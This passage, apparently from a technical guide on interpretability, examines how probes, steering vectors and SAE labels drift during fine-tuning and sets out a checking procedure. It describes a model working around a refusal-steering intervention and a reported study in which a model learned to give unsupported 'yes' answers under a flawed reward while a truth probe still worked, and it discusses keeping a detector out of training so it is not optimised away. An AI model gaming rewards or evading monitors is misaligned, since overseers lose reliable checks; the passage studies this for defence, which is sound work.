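One possible reason is that the model's refusal direction had turned. If it turned by 60 degrees, adding 4 units along the old direction would supply only 4 × cos 60° = 2 units along the new one. If that were the whole explanation, recomputing the vector from the trained model would restore the full effect. Bhalla and colleagues tried this and recovered only part of the effect. So the label was partly out of date, and the models also seem to have become less responsive to refusal directions of this kind.

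Bhalla and colleagues think the model was working around the intervention. Training on the data pushed it to refuse less, while the steering was meant to amplify refusals through one particular route. Steering on the rejected answers left the vector more usable. Filtering and reward shaping also avoided most of the problem.

This matters to a developer who wants to keep a steering vector in reserve for emergencies, because training with the vector could weaken it. It also shows a gap in the probe studies, which tested only whether a probe can still detect a concept. A direction can remain useful for detection after it stops being useful for control.

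### Ordinary drift

Labels can also go out of date when nobody uses them in training. The evidence on how quickly this happens is mixed. Anthropic's work on neurons suggests that many labels should survive fine-tuning, but the named concepts in Steerling-8B became less distinct from the unnamed ones during instruction tuning.

In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a label survived a large change in behaviour. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model with 3 billion parameters to say whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. A "yes" earned the reward without a proof, but a "no" earned it only with valid supporting work, which the model initially produced 77% of the time. If the reward is 1, an unsupported "yes" earns 1 and an attempted "no" earns 0.77 on average, so training favours the unsupported "yes". Under rewards of this kind, the model almost stopped saying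 "no". A linear probe from before the training still detected whether the conclusion followed, so a working "truth" probe doesn't show that a model answers truthfully.

Some drift is easy to repair by changing the probe's threshold. Suppose a probe with a threshold of 0.5 scores two toxic replies at 0.8 and 0.7 and two clean ones at 0.3 and 0.2. After training, the scores are 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10. The probe still ranks every toxic reply above every clean one, so its AUC is still perfect, but it no longer flags anything. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes it flag both toxic replies and neither clean one. Wehner and Fritz suspect that much of the change in their probes was of this kind.

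Slow changes in direction are harder to notice, and comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss them. If a concept's direction turns by 5 degrees between checkpoints, it will look almost unchanged each time, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. After 12 such turns, it will have moved 60 degrees if every turn went the same way, or about 17 degrees if each went in a new, unrelated direction.

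Refitting a probe and comparing its direction with the old one doesn't measure this turn reliably either. Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on different samples from the same model, and their average cosine similarity was only 0.25. A developer who saw that figure between two checkpoints might conclude that the concept had moved when nothing had changed. It is better to compare how well the old and new probes classify the same fresh examples:

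| Result on fresh examples | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The old probe works at its old threshold | Little relevant drift | Keep the label |
| The old probe ranks examples well but flags too many or too few | The scores have shifted | Reset the threshold |
| The old probe fails and a new one works | The concept's representation has changed | Replace the probe and repeat the causal tests |
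| Both fail | The concept has become hard to read, or too few examples remain | Stop using the label and test behaviour directly |

SAE features are more awkward because a new SAE can produce quite different features even if the model hasn't changed. It seems safer to keep the old SAE, check its labels on new activations and watch whether its reconstruction error grows.

How often labels need redoing probably depends on the learning rate, the data and the concept, and none of this evidence supports a fixed interval, such as every 1,000 steps. Checking a label takes far less work than writing one, so a developer can check often and relabel only the parts whose labels fail.

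### A checking procedure

For a training run that acts on labelled parts, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Record a baseline.** Before training, measure each label's precision and recall at the threshold that training will use, on texts that include near misses. For steering vectors, record the effect at several strengths.
2. **Set aside a different kind of detector.** Keep it out of the reward, the choice of data and the choice of checkpoint. If a bad model has a 10% chance of passing and the developer keeps trying new runs, the chance that at least one of ten bad models passes is 65%. Keep a count of how often anyone uses the detector.
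3. **Train a control.** Run the same training without the interpretability signal. If a label fails in both runs, ordinary drift is the likely cause. If it fails only in the run that used the signal, the signal is the main suspect.
4. **Check the labels during training.** Do this often at first, and again whenever the data, the reward or the learning rate changes. Use new text from the current model, and have people or a different language model grade it. With 100 flagged examples per check, a fall in precision from 90% to 80% is only about twice the typical sampling error. With 400 it is about four times.
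5. **Compare each result with the baseline as well as the last check.** If a label fails, pause the part of the training that depends on it until someone has repaired the label.
6. **Repeat the causal tests.** Check that every part that training acts on still affects the output as its label predicts.
7. **Measure the behaviour first and run the reserved detector last.** If the behaviour looks good but the detector raises an alarm, find out why before training any further. Adjusting the run until the alarm stops would turn the detector into another training signal, and the developer would then need a new one.
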